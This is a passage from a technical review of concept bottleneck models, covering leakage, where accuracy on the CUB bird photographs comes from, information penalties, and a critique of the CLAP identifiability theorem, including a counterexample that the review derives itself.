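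- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ). The correctable part of a concept adds as much about the label as the true concept would.

Localization rules out a residual R that contains the whole posterior. With such an R, the correctable parts would add no information, and a head's predictions could stay the same whatever corrections were made.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss computed under full *concept interventions*. During training, the model replaces all its concept predictions with the true values, leaves the residuals in place, predicts the label, and pays the usual log loss. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest average loss is the entropy of the label given C and R:

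H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), which cannot exceed I(Y; X | C). Minimising the loss therefore makes the residuals as close to sufficient as the network allows.

This proof assumes that corrections change only the concept parts, so it does not explain how localization arises. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected values where they appear is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

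His main experiment compared a hybrid model with an independent one on the bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 concepts, from seven randomly chosen groups such as wing colour. The hybrid model's linear head took in the 22 concept scores and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The independent model's head was trained on the true concept values, so it had little opportunity to learn to exploit leakage.

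| | Leaky hybrid | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. By this measure, the two models recognised the concepts almost equally well.

Correcting concepts also helped the hybrid, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. A hybrid of the same size trained without the extra loss hardly responded to corrections. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make a model impossible to correct.

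The evidence on interpretability is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the hybrid's linear head with those in the independent model's. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. With the extra loss, the hybrid therefore gives its named concepts much the same relative importance as the independent model does.

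But the size of a weight does not measure how much an input contributes to a prediction. Five hundred small weights can together contribute more than five large ones, and a weight can be small because its input takes large values. The sidechannel independence score would be a more direct test. If the hybrid's bottleneck mode were no more accurate than the independent model, its two modes would have to disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs.

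Another of his experiments suggests that responding to corrections is a weak test of interpretability. He trained an otherwise opaque network with the intervention loss but without a loss for predicting concepts. Correcting 22 of its neurons improved its accuracy, and those neurons predicted the concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 81%. He takes this as a sign that the intervention loss encourages localization. The result also shows that a network can respond well to corrections while most of what it computes remains unexplained.

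A model without leakage bases its prediction on the listed concepts alone, so they account for that prediction completely, even when it is wrong. In the hybrid, they account for only part of the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can explain its outputs only partially too. This is true of the bird's actual species, which depends on features missing from the list, but not of the model's prediction. Someone who mainly wants accurate answers and a way to correct them has good reason to choose the hybrid, but an auditor who needs to know everything a decision was based on does not.

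### Where the accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

The bird photographs, known as CUB, are the standard test for concept models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined whether the concepts can explain models' accuracy on these photographs.

Each photograph originally had its own concept labels from one annotator. With Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, a bird gets the label for its species' leg colour even if its legs are hidden. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs.

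Whether the list is complete depends on the labels. It is complete with the majority-vote labels, since no two species have the same set of values. With the labels for individual photographs, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the true concept values correctly identified only 37.5% of the birds. They treat this as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because single annotators make mistakes and an image may show more than a yes-or-no label records. A classifier with more training data might also do better, as there are only about 59 photographs per species.

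The independent model in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment reached 47.6% with 22 concepts, more than this reference for all 112. Because it was trained on majority-vote labels, even this model, which was meant to have minimal leakage, may have identified the species and inferred concepts that were not visible.

To trace the source of a model's accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues train a linear classifier on its concept scores and another on the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. They define two differences:

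bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − accuracy from its concept scores

encoding gap = accuracy from its concept scores − accuracy from the rounded scores

A large bypass gap suggests that the model uses information outside its scores. A large encoding gap means that the exact values of the scores carry information about the species that rounding removes. The results, in per cent and percentage points, were:

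| Concept labels | Model | Own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap | Encoding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| per species | ordinary | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| per species | embedding | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| per photograph | ordinary | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| per photograph | embedding | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 | 13.5 |

The ordinary model's head receives only the concept scores, so its bypass gap cannot come from a real bypass. The gap probably reflects differences in how the head and the linear classifier were trained, which suggests that gaps up to about 4 points mean little. The embedding model's gap of 15.3 points is well above that. A linear classifier on its full embeddings matched the model's own accuracy, so the information missing from the concept scores was in the embeddings.

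Gaps can be small even when the concepts are unsound, because a network can recognise a species as a whole and then output the concepts that go with it. When concepts are labelled per species, rounding the scores makes almost no difference, and the rounded scores are still enough to identify 69% of the birds.

To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues compared networks that compute each concept score from the whole photograph with networks that use one small patch. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores. It was 72% accurate with scores from the whole photograph, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Much of the information about the species therefore seems to come from outside the patch. But the networks also differed in other ways, and small patches make real concepts harder to recognise. Concept accuracy fell from 96%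 with the whole photograph to 90% with the 33-pixel patches and 76% with the 9-pixel patches.

Even with small patches, the model did not always use the right part of the image. When concepts were labeled by species, it often predicted wing and tail concepts from the highly distinctive head. In another test, blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the embedding model's concept scores by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone checking the scores would have had little indication of why the prediction changed.

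Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be benign. They ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### A penalty that raised accuracy

A penalty on information does not always lower accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the total information the concept layer holds about the input, while training the model to predict the true concepts and the label. They added two versions of the penalty to several existing designs. The table shows label accuracy in per cent for whichever version of the penalty did better in each case. AwA2 contains photographs of animals, and aPY is a more varied collection.

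| Model | Birds | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted network | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| soft, jointly trained | 70.8 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| the same with the penalty | 72.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| autoregressive | 76.1 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| the same with the penalty | 77.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |

The penalty helped every design on the bird dataset, but results on AwA2 were mixed. The best concept model on aPY beat the unrestricted network by 1.3 points. On the bird dataset, the best one reached 77.8%, which was 14 points below the unrestricted network.

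These results are compatible with those of Almudévar and colleagues, who deliberately removed concepts that the label depended on. The bird models had the complete list of concepts, so they could discard other information without lowering the best achievable accuracy. Discarding it may also have made it easier to learn from limited data.

The penalty may not have worked by removing information. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that ordinary concept models kept less information about the input than the penalised versions did. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features.

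The penalty reduced leakage on the bird data, but leaving out concepts increased it by more. The *oracle impurity score* measures this leakage, and it rises when concept scores reveal more about other concepts than the true concept values do. For the soft, jointly trained model, the penalty lowered the score from 4.7 to 2.0. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised it to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it.

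## A proof of optimal accuracy from a model of how the data arise

Checking whether a list of concepts is complete is hard because it requires the posterior for whole images. Taeb and colleagues use no such list. They assume that hidden factors produced each image, and that a few of these factors contain all the information the image has about the label. Their method, CLAP ("concept learning and prediction"), looks for those few factors using only images and labels. They prove that, under certain assumptions, CLAP finds these factors and can predict from them alone without losing accuracy.

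### The assumed origin of an image

A patient's label Y (which diseases the patient has) affects the *core factors* Z_c, such as the shapes of the heart and lungs. *Style factors* Z_s, such as the patient's build or the type of scanner, do not depend on the label. Together they produce the image:

X = f\*(Z_c, Z_s) + ε

Here f\* is an unknown function, and ε is noise that is independent of the factors and the label. Among patients with label y, the core factors are independent of the style factors, and both follow normal distributions:

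Z_c ~ N(μ_y, D_y) and Z_s ~ N(μ, G)

The label can change the means and variances of the core factors. The variances are the diagonal entries of D_y, and the other entries are zero, so the core factors are independent of one another among patients with the same label. The style factors may be correlated, but their distribution is the same for every label. With 14 yes-or-no diseases, y is one of 16,384 combinations, each with its own means and variances.

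A small example has one core factor and two equally common groups, healthy and sick patients. The factor is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among healthy patients and 2 among sick ones, so values far from 0 in either direction make disease more likely. The probability of disease is 0.33 when the factor is 0 and 0.69 when it is 2 or −2. The most accurate rule predicts disease when the factor is more than 1.36 away from 0. The diagnosis is never certain, because both densities are positive everywhere.

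Whether a factor is core or style depends only on its statistical relationship to the label. If a hospital used one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, the scanner's marks on an image would depend on the label and count as a core factor. The best possible classifier would use them too, so a guarantee of optimal accuracy does not protect against such shortcuts.

### Two autoencoders with one decoder

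CLAP is built from variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder has a prior p(z) over the hidden factors, a decoder p(x | z) that generates images from factors, and an encoder q(z | x) that guesses the factors from an image. Ideally, training would make the observed images as probable as possible, but computing the probability of an image means averaging over all possible factors, which takes too long. Training therefore maximises a lower bound:

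log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the encoder's numbers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and subtracting it keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The two sides are equal when the encoder gives exactly the distribution of z that the prior and decoder imply for that image.

CLAP maximises a sum of three parts:

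L_p + L_cl − λρ

The prediction part, L_p, comes from the same kind of bound for the image and label together:

L_p = E_q[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_c)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The added term, log p(y | z_c), is the negative of the head's log loss, and the head receives only the core features. Taeb and colleagues show that L_p alone is enough for optimal prediction. But it does not determine what the individual features mean. Two features that each mix heart shape with lung shape can carry the same information as one feature for each organ, and the head can predict equally well from either pair.

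The concept-learning part, L_cl, is a bound on the probability of the image given its label:

L_cl = E_q′[log p(x | z)] − KL(q′(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y))

In this part, the core features must be independent within every label. If the label changes the variances of heart shape and lung shape by different ratios, any mixtures of the two will be dependent under at least one label, so only the unmixed features meet this requirement. However, the encoder q′ takes the label as an input, so it can't be used to diagnose a new patient, whose label is unknown.

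Sharing one decoder between the two parts solves this problem, because the decoder fixes what each feature means. If raising feature 3 makes the heart wider in the generated image, then any encoder must give feature 3 a high value for the decoder to rebuild a wide heart. If there is no noise and the decoder is one-to-one, only one set of feature values rebuilds a given image exactly, so both encoders have to produce it. The encoder in L_p therefore learns the separated features without needing the label. After training, CLAP keeps that encoder and the head, and uses the decoder to show people what each feature does.

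The penalty ρ counts the features in use. A core feature counts once, whether the head, the decoder or both use it. Once the head uses a feature, the decoder can use it without increasing the penalty, which discourages using separate sets of features for prediction and drawing. The penalty also removes surplus features if the designer has allowed for more features than there are true factors. For training, Taeb and colleagues replace the count with a sum of the lengths of the features' weight vectors, which is easier to optimise.

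### The theorem

Their main theorem has the following assumptions:

- The data follow the model above, with no noise (ε = 0).
- The true function f\* and the trained decoder are continuous and one-to-one, so different factors always give different images.
- Some pair of label values changes the variance of every core factor, by a different ratio for each.
- The model has at least as many core features and style features as there are true factors of each kind.
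- The Bayes classifier from the true core factors belongs to the class of simple heads.
- There is unlimited data, training reaches the global maximum of the objective, and λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

Under these assumptions, the two encoders give identical features. The core features Ẑ_c are the true core factors, apart from their order and scale, and they satisfy

P(Y | Ẑ_c) = P(Y | X)

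This means the features are sufficient for the label, so the guarantee holds for every loss function, not just zero-one loss.

Because CLAP trains its head with log loss, the assumption about the head requires the class of heads to contain one that outputs the true posterior. A head that only gives the right boundary between labels is not enough. The linear head that Taeb and colleagues use in their experiments conflicts with the assumption about variances, as a later section explains.

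### Why the core factors lose no accuracy

The central step of the accuracy proof takes one line:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, Z_c) = P(Y | Z_c)

Conditioning on the core factors Z_c as well as the image X doesn't change the label's probability, because without noise a one-to-one f\* lets us compute the factors from the image. We can then drop X, because the label affects the image only through the core factors.

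It remains to show that training finds features as good as the true ones. The head's term in L_p reaches its upper limit only when the head outputs P(Y | X). The remaining terms reach their upper limits when the model reproduces the true distribution of images. The true factors, combined with the right decoder and head, reach all these limits at once. Every global maximum must therefore reach them all, because no term can exceed its limit to offset a shortfall in another. So at every global maximum, the head outputs P(Y | X).

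Without noise, the reconstruction and KL terms are both infinite at a perfect fit, so the objective has no ordinary maximum. In the proof, "maximised" in effect means that the model reproduces the distribution of images exactly and that the encoder inverts the decoder.

The accuracy proof doesn't use the assumption about variances, and Taeb and colleagues leave it out of their separate lemma for L_p. The normal distributions matter only because the model must be able to reproduce the data. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use a similar model, in which images also come, without noise, from factors that depend on the class and factors that don't. These factors can have any smooth, positive densities, not just normal ones. Their theorems are about recovering concepts rather than accuracy, but the one-line proof still applies to their model because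 the image determines the class-dependent factors, which contain all the image's information about the class.

Unlimited data and a global maximum would also make an ordinary, sufficiently flexible neural network optimal. The theorem adds that CLAP can reach the same accuracy even though it must also rebuild the image, keep its core features independent within each label, and use as few features as possible. These requirements don't reduce accuracy because the theorem assumes that the data come from factors that meet them.

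The theorem therefore assumes that a sufficient set of concepts exists, and the proof shows that the method finds one. Some sufficient representation always exists, since the posterior is one. The substantial assumption is that one exists whose factors are normally distributed and independent within each label. The proof gives no reason to expect a particular set of x-rays to satisfy this assumption.

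*ReCAP* (2026), a later paper on human-chosen concepts, makes a similar assumption, that the list of true concepts is complete. It describes a system that obtains predicted concepts one at a time until it is ready to give a diagnosis, and notes that the concept predictor may discard information about the label. CLAP's theorem rules out this loss by assuming that there is no noise and that training succeeds completely.

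### What noise changes

With noise, the core factors still carry all of the image's information about the label, but the image no longer determines them. The posterior becomes an average over the values that the factors might have:

P(Y | X = x) = ∫ P(Y | z_c) p(z_c | x) dz_c

This is the continuous version of the earlier sum over combinations of concepts. To compute it, a head needs the distribution of the factors given the image, but when CLAP classifies a new image, it represents the core factors by the mean of the encoder's distribution.

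In the example with one core factor, suppose the possible images lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve. The middle of the horseshoe corresponds to a factor of 0, and its two arms almost touch at the points for −2 and 2. The function from factor to image is still continuous and one-to-one, but a little noise makes −2 and 2 indistinguishable. For an image from where the arms almost touch, the factor is about equally likely to be near −2 or near 2. The probability of disease is about 0.69 in either case, but the mean of the factor is 0. The mean is also 0 for an image from the middle of the horseshoe, where the probability of disease is about 0.33. The best predictions for the two images differ, but a head that receives only the mean must make the same prediction for both.

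Noise also undermines the training argument. The gap between log p(x, y) and the bound L_p is

KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x, y))

This gap can be zero only if the label adds no information about the factors once the image is known. That is true without noise, because the image already determines the factors. With noise, the label generally does add information. If an x-ray is unclear, for example, learning that the patient is sick makes an extreme value of the factor more likely. In that case the encoder in L_p, which does not receive the label, cannot match p(z | x, y) or agree with the encoder in L_cl, which does receive it. The theorem's statement that the two encoders give identical features therefore fails as well.

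Taeb and colleagues extend part of their result to noisy images. They show that if the Fourier transform of the noise density is never negative, the encoder in L_cl gives the right distribution of the core factors, up to order and scale. Their argument divides by the transform, so the condition should instead be that the transform is never zero. Normally distributed noise meets both conditions. But this result covers only the encoder that needs the label, and they prove nothing about the classifier's accuracy on noisy images.

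The loss may be small in practice. An image has thousands of pixels, and if each core factor affects many of them, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel will mostly average out. The image then nearly determines the factors, and the features can support predictions close to the best possible. Averaging does not help with a factor hidden from view, such as the part of a lung that lies behind the heart.

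### When the concepts cause the label

In CLAP's model, the disease affects the organs and the organs affect the image, so predicting the disease from the image means predicting a cause from its effect. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this *anticausal* prediction. It also gives a test for the opposite case: the image causes the annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation.

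Editing an x-ray does not change whether the patient is ill, so a true diagnosis fits CLAP's model. But software extracted the labels in the chest x-ray data from radiologists' written reports, with an expected accuracy above 90%, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NIH Chest X-ray dataset*. A radiologist who had seen an edited image might have written a different report, so by this test the image is a cause of the label.

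The one-line proof also works if the core factors cause the label, instead of the label causing them, and the style factors are unrelated to the label. The image still adds no information about the label once the core factors are known. Without noise, the image still determines the core factors, so P(Y | X) = P(Y | Z_c) as before.

However, the core factors may no longer be independent within each label. This happens in one of the test sets that Taeb and colleagues used, MPI3D, which consists of pictures of objects that vary in colour, shape and size. They computed four yes-or-no labels from these properties. For cones, two of the labels work as follows:

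- One label is 1 if the cone is small and is white, green, brown or olive.
- Another label is 1 if the cone is large and is green, red or blue.

The other two labels depend only on shape, and together they identify the cones. Among the cones for which both of the labels above are 0, the small ones are red or blue, and the large ones are white, brown or olive. Size and colour are therefore strongly dependent within this group, even if all combinations are equally common in the whole dataset. CLAP's model requires them to be independent there, so it cannot describe these data exactly.

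When the model cannot fit the data, the true factors no longer maximise every part of the objective at once. The global maximum may then trade some accuracy for a better fit to the images. The outcome also depends on the weight given to prediction in training, which makes no difference under the theorem's assumptions.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) instead assumes that the labels depend on the hidden factors. It considers many prediction tasks that share one representation, each with its own matrix of coefficients, and proves that, under certain conditions, making these matrices sparse leads to features that match the factors. Here too, a suitable representation and a simple head exist by assumption, so optimal accuracy again depends on how the labels are assumed to arise.

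### Accuracy on artificial images

CLAP was more than 99% accurate on three image datasets: MPI3D, Shapes3D (computer-generated objects in a coloured room) and SmallNORB (black-and-white pictures of objects under varying light). Taeb and colleagues computed each label from two or three properties of the image. For example, one Shapes3D label is 1 when the object's size is at most 5 and its hue is at least 3, on scales that start at 0. If these properties are always visible, the Bayes error is zero, so CLAP's accuracy is within one percentage point of the best possible.

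But these data do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Most of the properties take only a few distinct values, so they are not normally distributed, and the properties determine the label rather than the reverse. Every image in these datasets also determines its label with certainty, which is impossible under CLAP's model. The results therefore suggest that the method can be accurate even when several of the assumptions fail, but they do not test the theorem.

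A model can also reach high accuracy on these tasks without learning the factors. The three SmallNORB labels depend only on whether the object's type number is at least 5 and whether the lighting number is below 3. A representation of just those two facts would be enough for perfect accuracy, although SmallNORB has nine types of object and six lighting conditions.

Taeb and colleagues also trained reduced versions of CLAP on MPI3D. With only the prediction part L_p, the features were still fully predictive, but changing a single feature altered several properties of the object at once. This agrees with their analysis, in which L_p provides the accuracy and L_cl separates the concepts. Without the penalty ρ, the model used some features for prediction and others for drawing. When trained with one label instead of four, the model separated the concepts less well.

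CLAP's settings for each dataset were chosen by looking at how the generated training images changed as each feature was varied. This uses no test data and matches the paper's proposal that an expert should help select the model. But it favors features that look distinct, which partly explains why CLAP's features look distinct. It may also have passed over a version that was at least as accurate, because accuracy was not a criterion.

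The weight on the prediction term ranged from 10 for Shapes3D to 200 for the x-rays. A large weight is understandable because each image has 4,096 pixels to rebuild and only a few labels to predict. Under the theorem's assumptions, any positive weight would give the same result, so if the weight matters in practice, the trained models do not closely satisfy those assumptions.

### Accuracy on chest x-rays

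On the chest x-rays, CLAP had an accuracy of 0.903, and Taeb and colleagues compared it only with CCVAE, which had 0.898. CCVAE, from *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon and Torr, 2020), is also a variational autoencoder, and it learns the characteristics that go with a label, such as what makes a face look young. Taeb and colleagues did not report the accuracy of an unrestricted network.

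The standard test set has 25,596 images with 14 labels each, or 358,344 decisions, and the counts published by Hugging Face add up to 27,206 positive labels. Predicting "no disease" every time would therefore be right 92.4% of the time, which gives a simpler reference for accuracy.

Taeb and colleagues used the standard test set but do not say how they combined the results for the 14 diseases into a single accuracy. If 0.903 is the share of all decisions that were right, CLAP made more mistakes than the rule that ignores the image, and its accuracy was at least 2.1 percentage points below the best possible. 0.903 could also be the share of images with all 14 labels right, but that is hard to believe. Only 38.5% of the test images have no disease label, so CLAP would have had to identify the exact combination of diseases in most of the others.

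Such a shortfall would mean that the x-ray experiment does not show optimal accuracy in practice. It would not contradict the theorem, because real training uses limited data and may not reach the global maximum, and x-rays may not follow the assumed model.

CLAP also worked with x-rays shrunk from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 64 by 64. A shrunken image is itself a representation of the original, and using it can raise the Bayes error. Even if CLAP were optimal for the small images, a classifier that used the full-size ones might do better.

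Adding an unrestricted network to the comparison would not help much if accuracy were the only measure. ChestMNIST uses the same x-rays, according to *A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks*. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that two unrestricted networks, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B4, were 94.81% and 94.84% accurate on ChestMNIST. Always answering "no disease" would be right 94.8% of the time over the whole collection, which has a smaller share of positive labels than the standard test set. The networks' accuracies may come from a different test set than CLAP's, so the gap between 0.948 and 0.903 does not show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

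The two networks differed much more in ROC-AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section. DenseNet-121 scored 70.8% and EfficientNet-B4 scored 82.7%. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (Mosquera, Ferrer and Milone, 2021) found that researchers often evaluate such models with measures that mostly reflect performance on the more common class and can hide poor performance on the rarer one.

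Log loss would be an even more direct test, because the theorem concerns the whole posterior, not just the most probable label. If CLAP's features are sufficient for the label, its head should be able to match the log loss of the best unrestricted network on the same images. Taeb and colleagues report neither log loss nor ROC-AUC for the x-rays.

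## Whether the proof recovers the true concepts

Matching the best possible log loss would not show that CLAP's features are heart shape and lung shape. Any invertible remixing of a sufficient representation is also sufficient, because the head can undo the remixing before it predicts. In the four-x-ray example, signs A and B are together sufficient for the label. Sign A and the property "both signs are present or both are absent" are also sufficient, because together they determine B. No radiologist looks for that property, but both pairs allow the same lowest loss under any loss function. Requiring a simple head does not always rule out such remixing. If a linear head works on two features, another linear head works equally well on their sum and difference.

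Identifying the concepts therefore requires assumptions about how the images arise. Hidden factors are *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines them, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. According to CLAP's theorem, the core factors are identifiable from images and labels, and two label values can be enough. But one step of the proof is false, and the theorem fails as a result, although the part about accuracy still holds.

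### Why images alone are not enough

For some years, researchers tried to separate hidden factors by training autoencoders on unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. If there are at least two factors, and they are independent and have a density, then infinitely many one-to-one functions map them to new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on every original factor.

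Rotating two independent standard normal factors by 45 degrees mixes them without changing their joint distribution. For other distributions, one can transform each factor to a standard normal, rotate, and then reverse the transformations. A decoder that first undoes this mixing generates the same images from the new factors as the original decoder did from the old ones. More unlabelled images cannot help identify the original factors, because both models predict the same distribution of images.

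Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the method. The team found no reliable way to select the good models without labels for the true factors.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by letting the distribution of the factors change with a second observed variable, such as a class label. The factors must be independent given any value of that variable. CLAP later used the same requirement to rule out mixed features.

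### How two labels rule out linear mixing

Taeb and colleagues apply this idea in a lemma about the concept-learning part of CLAP's objective. Write Z for the true factors and Ẑ for the learned features. At a perfect fit, the model generates the right distribution of images for each label. Without noise, each image comes from exactly one value of Z and exactly one value of Ẑ, so some continuous one-to-one function g links them:

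Z = g(Ẑ)

For every label, both Z and Ẑ follow normal distributions with independent core factors. Taeb and colleagues infer that g must be linear, so that Z = MẐ for some matrix M. (A constant shift is also possible, and harmless.)

They then compare two labels. Let Σ*₀ and Σ*₁ be the covariance matrices of the true factors under the two labels, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ those of the learned features. A linear map changes covariances by the rule Σ* = MΣMᵀ. Applying the rule to both labels and combining the results gives

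MR = R\*M, where R = Σ₁Σ₀⁻¹ and R\* = Σ\*₁(Σ\*₀)⁻¹

Both R and R\* are diagonal. For a core factor, the diagonal entry is the ratio of its two variances. For a style factor it is 1, because style factors have the same distribution under both labels. Written out entry by entry, the equation says

M_ij (R_j − R\*_i) = 0

True factor i can depend on learned feature j only if their ratios are equal. The theorem assumes that the ratios of the true core factors differ from one another and from 1. Each true core factor therefore depends on a single learned feature, and only the order and scale are undetermined.

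For example, suppose two core factors each have variance 1 among healthy patients, and variances 2 and 3 among sick patients. The sum and the difference of the factors are uncorrelated among the healthy but have a correlation of −0.2 among the sick, so the model cannot use them as its features. If both variances were 2 among the sick, the sum and the difference would be uncorrelated in both groups, and the data could not rule them out.

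### The step that fails

The argument about ratios is correct, but it relies on g being linear. Taeb and colleagues justify this by stating that continuous one-to-one functions that preserve normality are linear. This is true for a single factor, except that the function may also add a constant. Such a function must always rise or always fall, and only a straight line then maps every percentile of one normal distribution to the right percentile of the other.

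With two factors, a function can preserve their joint distribution without being linear. For example, suppose two independent standard normal factors are the coordinates of a point in the plane, and the function rotates the point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This maps each circle around the origin onto itself, and the density is constant along each circle, so the distribution does not change. But the function bends straight lines through the origin into spirals, so it isn't linear.

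This refutes the general statement but not yet the lemma, because a counterexample to the lemma needs a function g that preserves normality for both labels at once. Among the sick patients in the example, the density varies along each circle, so the spiral function would give them features that are not normally distributed.

### A function that preserves both groups

Such a function exists. The construction is this reference's own derivation, not a published result, so every step is given.

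Let p₀ be the density of the two factors among healthy patients, who follow N(0, I), and p₁ the density among sick patients, who follow N(0, diag(2, 3)). The logarithm of their ratio is

L(z) = log(p₁(z)/p₀(z)) = z₁²/4 + z₂²/3 − ½ log 6

Once we know how common the disease is, L determines its probability. L is constant along ellipses around the origin. The idea is to slide points along these ellipses at speeds that leave both densities unchanged. Let each point move with velocity

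v = χ(L) · J∇L / p₀

∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and J is a quarter turn, so J∇L points along the ellipse. The smooth function χ is zero except where L lies in a band of values above its minimum. The function F, which sends each point to its position after a fixed time, has three properties.

**F leaves L unchanged.** The velocity is at right angles to ∇L, so v·∇L = 0 and no point leaves its ellipse.

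**F preserves the healthy distribution.** A flow preserves a density p if div(pv) = 0, which means that as much probability enters every small region as leaves it. Here p₀v = χ(L)J∇L, and

div(χ(L)J∇L) = χ′(L) ∇L·J∇L + χ(L) div(J∇L)

The first term is zero because ∇L and J∇L are at right angles. The second is zero because div(J∇L) is the difference between the two mixed second derivatives of L, which are equal.

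**F preserves the sick distribution.** By the definition of L, p₁ = e^L p₀, so

div(p₁v) = e^L div(p₀v) + p₁ v·∇L = 0 + 0

F is continuous, and it is one-to-one because running the motion backwards undoes it. F moves points inside the band and leaves all others in place, including those near the origin, so it cannot be linear.

Suppose that CLAP learns the features Ẑ = F(Z), with a decoder that undoes F before drawing the image. In both groups, these features have the same distribution as the true factors, so they are independent within each label and their variances have the required ratios, 2 and 3. The decoder is continuous and one-to-one, the images are the same, and the model uses no more features than before. The same head gives the same probabilities, because L(Ẑ) = L(Z). CLAP's objective therefore reaches the same maximum as with the true factors. All the assumptions of the theorem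 can hold, and accuracy and log loss are the best possible, but the learned features are not simply the true factors reordered or rescaled.

Suppose the factors are heart shape and lung shape. We can choose χ so that F carries the point (2, 0) a quarter of the way around its ellipse, to (0, 1.73). A patient with heart shape 2 and lung shape 0 then gets the features 0 and 1.73, while a patient near the origin gets the true values, so no single name fits the first feature. If the two groups are equally common, the model correctly gives the first patient a 53% chance of disease. If a doctor sees that the heart shape is really 2 and corrects the first feature from 0 to 2, the features become 2 and 1.73, and the model's probability rises to 75%. The doctor is right about the heart shape, but the correction replaces a correct probability with a wrong one.

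The "heart shape" feature can even depend on a style factor, such as the type of scanner. If we multiply v by a function of scanner type, F still preserves both distributions for every scanner. But the feature then changes when a hospital switches to a different type of scanner, even though the diagnosis does not.

Taeb and colleagues reuse the false statement in the proof of their main theorem and in their extension to noisy images, so the counterexample applies to both. The counterexample does not show that CLAP scrambles concepts in practice. In their experiments on artificial images, the generated pictures mostly changed in one property at a time. Training may favour simple functions, and F is not simple. But the theorem cannot explain the experimental success, because its assumptions allow scrambled features as well as the true ones.

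### More label values

One repair is to use more values of the label. Khemakhem and colleagues prove recovery for a broad class of distributions, and with normal factors the argument is short. Compare each label value y with a fixed one, y₀, through the difference

log p(x | y) − log p(x | y₀)

Each density involves an unknown term for how much the decoder stretches space at x. That term is the same for both labels, so it cancels in the difference, as do the style factors. This leaves a weighted sum of the core factors z_i and their squares z_i², plus a constant, with weights that depend on y. The learned features must give the same difference, in the same form.

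The n core factors z_i and their squares make 2n quantities. If 2n of these comparisons are linearly independent, we can solve for each z_i and each z_i² as a weighted sum of the learned features and their squares, plus a constant. If z_i depended on two learned features, z_i² would contain their product, and if z_i depended on the square of a feature, z_i² would contain that feature's fourth power. The sum can contain neither, so each z_i is a single learned feature, rescaled and shifted.

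The argument requires 2n comparisons and so 2n + 1 label values, the number Zheng and colleagues also give for this approach. Taeb and colleagues put Khemakhem's requirement at 2n or more, and present it as an advantage that they need only two values themselves. The counterexample has two factors and two label values, but the argument requires five values for two factors. Fewer than 2n + 1 values are sometimes enough, as the case of a single factor shows, but two are not enough in general.

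CLAP's experiments look better than its theorem on the number of label values. For the 14 diseases, the model had room for ten core features, which would require 21 label values, far fewer than the possible combinations of diseases. On MPI3D, the four labels depend on three factors, so the argument requires seven values, and 11 combinations occur. A single label has only two values, which may help explain why CLAP separated the concepts less well with one label than with four. On SmallNORB, however, two factors would require five values and only four combinations occur, yet the paper still reports separate concepts. The factors in these datasets are not normally distributed, so the counts are only a rough guide. Having enough values is also not sufficient, because the means and variances must change in enough different ways between them.

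If the label changes only the means, the squared terms cancel in the comparison. The learned features are then weighted sums of the true factors, and nothing separates those factors. Roughly speaking, Khemakhem and colleagues exclude this case when they claim that individual factors can be recovered.

### Piecewise-linear decoders
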